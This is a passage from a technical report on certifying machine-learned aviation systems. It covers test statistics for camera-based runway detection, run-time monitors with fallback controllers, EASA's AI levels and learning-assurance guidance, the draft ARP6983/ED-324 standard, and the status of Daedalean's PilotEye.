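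If the authority included clouds, fog and dusk among the disturbances, as Levy and Perl could suggest in reply, testers would have to simulate those conditions realistically and know how often each occurs. The certificate was meant to avoid both problems. Levy and Perl accept that the certificate would be meaningless if the range were badly chosen, and that it doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs. The method seems most useful for sensor noise, where engineers can measure the size and frequency of the disturbances. Having an authority set the acceptable failure rate before the tests is a good idea with any testing method.

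### Rendered, real and unfamiliar images

Most of these methods need more images than anyone can photograph, so engineers use simulated ones. Each substitute can differ from what it replaces. In the generator study, the flight simulator X-Plane replaced the real camera, and the generator replaced X-Plane. Katz and colleagues compared the generator with X-Plane and found that the network's estimates were about equally noisy on images from both, but they did not compare X-Plane with a real runway.

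Durand and colleagues used 5,000 rendered images for training, but their final test set consisted of 3,488 real images from nine flights. If the network found the runway in every image, and engineers treated the images as independent, they could claim a failure probability below 0.09% per image. But images from the same flight share the weather, the light and the camera, so they are not independent. Nine successful flights support only a claim that the failure probability is below about 28% per flight.

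Durand and colleagues also suggest flying some of the simulated test points to check the simulator. As with automatic landing, this can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the network fails on 1% of rendered images and 2% of real ones, the difference equals two standard errors with about 1,200 independent images of each kind. If it fails on one in a million rendered images and two in a million real ones, reaching the same threshold takes about 12 million of each.

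In service, a network should ideally signal when an image is unlike those it was trained on, but its own confidence is not a reliable signal of this. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate the corners of a runway and estimate its uncertainty about each one. On their runway images, the estimated uncertainty matched the actual errors well. They warn that on unfamiliar images the network may be highly confident and badly wrong, because it learned both tasks from the same images.

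They therefore added a geometric check, adapted from one that satellite-navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. The runway's true shape is known, so a program can calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners the network marked. If the mismatch is still larger than the corners' stated uncertainty allows, the system rejects the estimate. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so two coordinates are left over for detecting a contradiction.

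This check can catch a single misplaced corner without anyone having to list the conditions that might cause it, but it misses errors that are consistent with each other. If the network marks all four corners where they would appear from 10 metres further left, they fit that false position perfectly, and the system accepts it. A parallel strip of the same shape and size could have the same effect. The rate of such errors on unfamiliar images is part of the failure probability, and testers can't estimate it from the images on which the network works well.

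## Run-time monitors and what aviation regulators ask of learned systems

When engineers can't show that a neural controller fails rarely enough, they can add simpler parts that they can verify. A *run-time monitor* checks the controller in operation and switches to a *fallback*, a simpler controller, when something goes wrong. The network is still in control most of the time, but the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor and the fallback.

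### When to switch

The monitor has to hand over while the fallback can still prevent an accident. At regular intervals, it

1. measures the aircraft's state
2. calculates the worst state that the aircraft could reach before the next check
3. tests whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there
4. leaves the network in control if so, and otherwise switches to the fallback.

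The aircraft in the barrier certificate example, descending at 25 feet per second towards a minimum height, needs 37.5 feet to level off. A monitor that checks once a second has to switch to the fallback earlier than that, because the network may speed up the descent before the next check. If the network accelerates the aircraft downwards for that second at 8.33 feet per second squared, as hard as the fallback can slow it, the aircraft drops 29 feet and needs another 67 feet to level off. The monitor therefore has to switch if the aircraft is less than 96 feet above the minimum height. This rule works for any network, however badly trained, as long as the acceleration limits and the measurements are right.

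A run-time monitor needs measurements that don't come from the network it checks. If a monitor for TaxiNet used TaxiNet's own estimate of the distance from the centreline, it could not detect errors in that estimate. The monitor needs another sensor, such as satellite navigation, which can be less precise than the camera because it only has to show that the aircraft is nearing the edge of the taxiway.

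The fallback also needs a safe action to take. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a landing aircraft can usually climb away and try again. Collision avoidance is harder because no single manoeuvre is safe in every encounter. A verified fallback for a collision-avoidance network would have to be something like the ACAS X table, which the network was meant to replace.

### Multiplying the failure rates

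Let λ be the number of network failures per hour, m the share of them that the monitor misses, and f the share of handovers in which the fallback fails. The rate of dangerous failures is then

λ × (m + (1 − m) × f).

If the network fails once in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses one failure in 1,000 and the fallback always works, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is 1,000 times lower than the network's own rate but still 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. If the fallback also fails in one handover in 1,000, the combined rate doubles. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the same network, the monitor's miss rate and the fallback's failure rate can add up to no more than about 1 in 100,000.

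The network's failure rate is easier to demonstrate than the monitor's miss rate. By the zero-failure rule, 30,000 hours without a failure support a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95% confidence, and a hundred aircraft can fly that in 300 hours each. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, it must detect about 3,000 network failures without missing any. At one failure every 10,000 hours, collecting them in flight would take 30 million hours. Engineers therefore have to create failures artificially and argue that real ones will look similar.

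If the monitor is simple enough to verify, engineers can use Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument and multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the monitor contains any fault. A proof of the monitor's program can make that probability small, but it doesn't cover cases where the monitor's sensor can't detect the problem.

Both calculations assume that whatever makes the network fail doesn't also disable the monitor. Fog, for example, could make the network and the monitor fail together if each relies on a camera. The table shows how such common causes change the figure of 10⁻⁷, assuming that the fallback always works.

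| Share of network failures with a cause that also disables the monitor | Undetected failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, a monitor that is a thousand times better at detecting all other failures would lower the rate by only 1%. A different type of sensor would probably help much more.

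### What false alarms cost

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. If a false alarm makes a landing aircraft climb away once in 100 flight hours, and one in a million of these manoeuvres ends in a catastrophe, false alarms alone add 10⁻⁸ catastrophes per flight hour, ten times the limit for catastrophic failures. If a real failure occurs once in 10,000 hours, there would also be 100 false alarms for every real failure, so pilots might start to ignore the monitor.

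Valentin and colleagues' geometric check for camera landings shows how engineers set this balance. The program divides the mismatch at each runway corner by the network's stated uncertainty there, then squares the results and adds them up. If the network's errors really follow normal curves of the stated widths, this sum exceeds a threshold t with probability

e^(−t/2),

because the four corners leave two coordinates to spare. An engineer can therefore choose t to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

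The networks in the study processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. At 30 a second, a three-minute approach produces 5,400 images. A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images, or about five per approach. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 approaches requires a threshold of about 31, if the images are independent. Raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more errors. A misplaced corner that shifts the mismatch by five standard deviations adds about 25 to the sum, which is usually enough to trigger an alarm at 13.8 but not at 31.

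The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to the uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its stated standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated and this is left uncorrected, the sum is typically 1.44 times too large, and a threshold of 31 would produce false alarms in about one approach in nine instead of one in 1,000.

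They tested the check by simulating a common mistake on their validation images, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The sums for these images were clearly separated from the normal ones. They don't give a rate of misses or false alarms. Even if the check caught the mistake in all 1,261 validation images, that would show only that the miss rate for this mistake is below about 1 in 420. The last comparison in the published pseudocode also appears to be reversed, which would make it reject the good estimates, although the text describes the test correctly.

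### How EASA classifies AI

A manufacturer who wants approval for such a system in Europe has to deal with EASA. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI, according to how much the system does without a person:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or make a decision |
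| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically, under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A network that advises a pilot to climb would probably be at Level 1, one that taxis the aircraft under a pilot's supervision at Level 2, and one that flies a cargo aircraft with nobody on board at Level 3. EASA rates how dangerous a failure would be separately from these levels, using development assurance levels as it does for other airborne software.

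### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Every line of code should trace back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for a network's weights, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37. EASA therefore puts more emphasis on the data and on tests of the result, an approach it calls *learning assurance*. Its process has the shape of a W, with one V for the data and training and another for the finished program. Roughly, developers

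1. write requirements and define the operational design domain (ODD)
2. collect and label data, and check that it covers the domain
3. train the network and test it on data kept aside for this
4. convert it into a program for the flight computer
5. test that program on the flight computer, and check it against the requirements.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising EASA's latest draft, explains that the ODD substitutes for tracing code to requirements. It adds that EASA considers it impossible to check every behaviour of a learned system because there are too many possible inputs. That is true of camera images, but a VCAS network used only at grid points has few enough inputs to check them all, as the Safety Nets show.

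EASA also wants evidence that a network will work on inputs it wasn't trained on. One kind of evidence is a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the network can do in operation than on its training data. A simple version uses the number H of different networks that training could have produced. With 95% confidence, the error rate in operation exceeds the error rate on n training examples by at most

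√((ln H + 3) / (2n)).

A tiny network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln H is about 5,545. With 10,000 training images, the bound is 53 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take 28 million images. Tighter bounds exist, but a separate test set is often more informative. The network is fixed before the test begins, so there is only one version to consider, and 3,000 test images without an error support an error rate below 0.1%. Both methods require independent images drawn from the operating distribution, and camera systems lack them.

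The installed network needs its own tests because converting it for the flight computer can change its outputs. Engineers often round the weights to save memory. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and each is stored in 8 bits, rounding changes a weight by up to 0.004. A neuron with 50 inputs between 0 and 1 could then be off by 0.2, which may be enough to turn "climb" into "do not descend" when the two have nearly equal scores. For VCAS, engineers could rerun all 36.5 million grid points on the flight computer. For a camera network, they can repeat the image tests, but these cover only the images in the test set.

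### Guidance, drafts and law

Most of what EASA has written about AI is not yet binding. This was the position in early October 2026:

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | AI in general, with an article on aviation | Law, with duties phased in |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
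| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Draft rules |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft guidance |

In Issue 02, EASA warns that its objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and that meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. EASA can still refer to these objectives in the conditions it sets for an individual project. The paper applies its guidelines in part to several test cases, including a visual landing system studied with the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing.

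EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the AI Act, as the first step towards binding requirements. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

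Proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft would allow an independent "operational oversight system" to take over supervision from the human at Level 3. Such a system would be a kind of run-time monitor, so the same arithmetic would apply.

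The blog post also describes two ways a developer could get credit for operating experience or safety benefits. The first is "shadow operations", in which the AI runs in real service to gather data. Engineers could use them to collect the 30,000 hours needed to support a network failure rate of 10⁻⁴. But if the network has no control over the aircraft, these hours wouldn't reveal failures that its commands cause. The second is a reduction of one assurance level for a system that makes flying safer overall, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

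### The industry standard and the FAA

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. Zakrzewski, who developed the random tests for fuel-gauge networks, is secretary of the European group.

The SAE International and EUROCAE committee presented its draft standard to the FAA in August 2025. According to the slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may use it only up to assurance level C, the level for software whose failure could have major but not hazardous consequences, and not for the stricter levels A and B. The committee says it chose this scope to limit the risks of a new technology.

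The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on the gaps the standard would have for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The FAA has no finished rules for learned systems either. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported that the FAA and EASA were still developing guidance to adapt existing safety standards. The FAA distinguishes between "machine-learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and "machine-learning" systems, which keep changing in service. A fixed network is much simpler to test, because a system that changes after a test may no longer have the failure rate the test supported.

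### Has anyone certified a learned cockpit system?

The public project furthest along is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. It uses a camera on a small aircraft to look for other aircraft, birds and parachutes, including traffic that doesn't broadcast its position, and alerts the pilot. Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the project at the same time, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*.

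Daedalean planned to launch PilotEye in 2023, but the expected date later moved to early 2025 (Warwick, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*) and then to the end of 2025 (AIN, 2025). By the time of the AIN report, the two regulators had completed two of four planned audits.

No safety-critical AI had been certified in civil aviation by October 2025, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the American pilots' association. Later public reports don't mention an approval for Daedalean's PilotEye, but it may still have been approved. Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean.

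Most of the public evidence so far comes from the company. Its engineers train the network on video from flights over different regions, then fix the weights. They test each update before installing it on the ground. According to a product description on SourceHere, Ailumina Vista, the helicopter version, has flown more than 1,200 test hours and undergone extensive simulation. Even if the system never failed in those hours, they would support only a failure rate below about one in 400 hours. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for major failures, would take 300,000 hours without a failure. The regulators don't require such a demonstration for this system or for other airborne software.

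Level C is plausible for PilotEye because it is meant to supplement the pilot's eyesight and existing traffic systems. If it misses an aircraft, the pilot may still see it. The main new danger is that pilots look outside less because they rely on the camera.

Level C is two levels below level A, which is for catastrophic failures. The permitted failure rate for level C's severity class is 10,000 times higher than for level A's. Daedalean's long-term aim is autonomous flight control at up to level A, which the draft standard does not cover.

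A monitor could help close this gap. Under ARP4754, the existing guidelines for aircraft systems, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can in some cases combine a level A part with an independent level C part. The network could then stay at level C, but the monitor and fallback would have to meet level A and prevent the catastrophe without the network's help. Valentin and colleagues' check is not ready for that role, since they say it still needs validation in a much wider range of conditions, including on real-world images.
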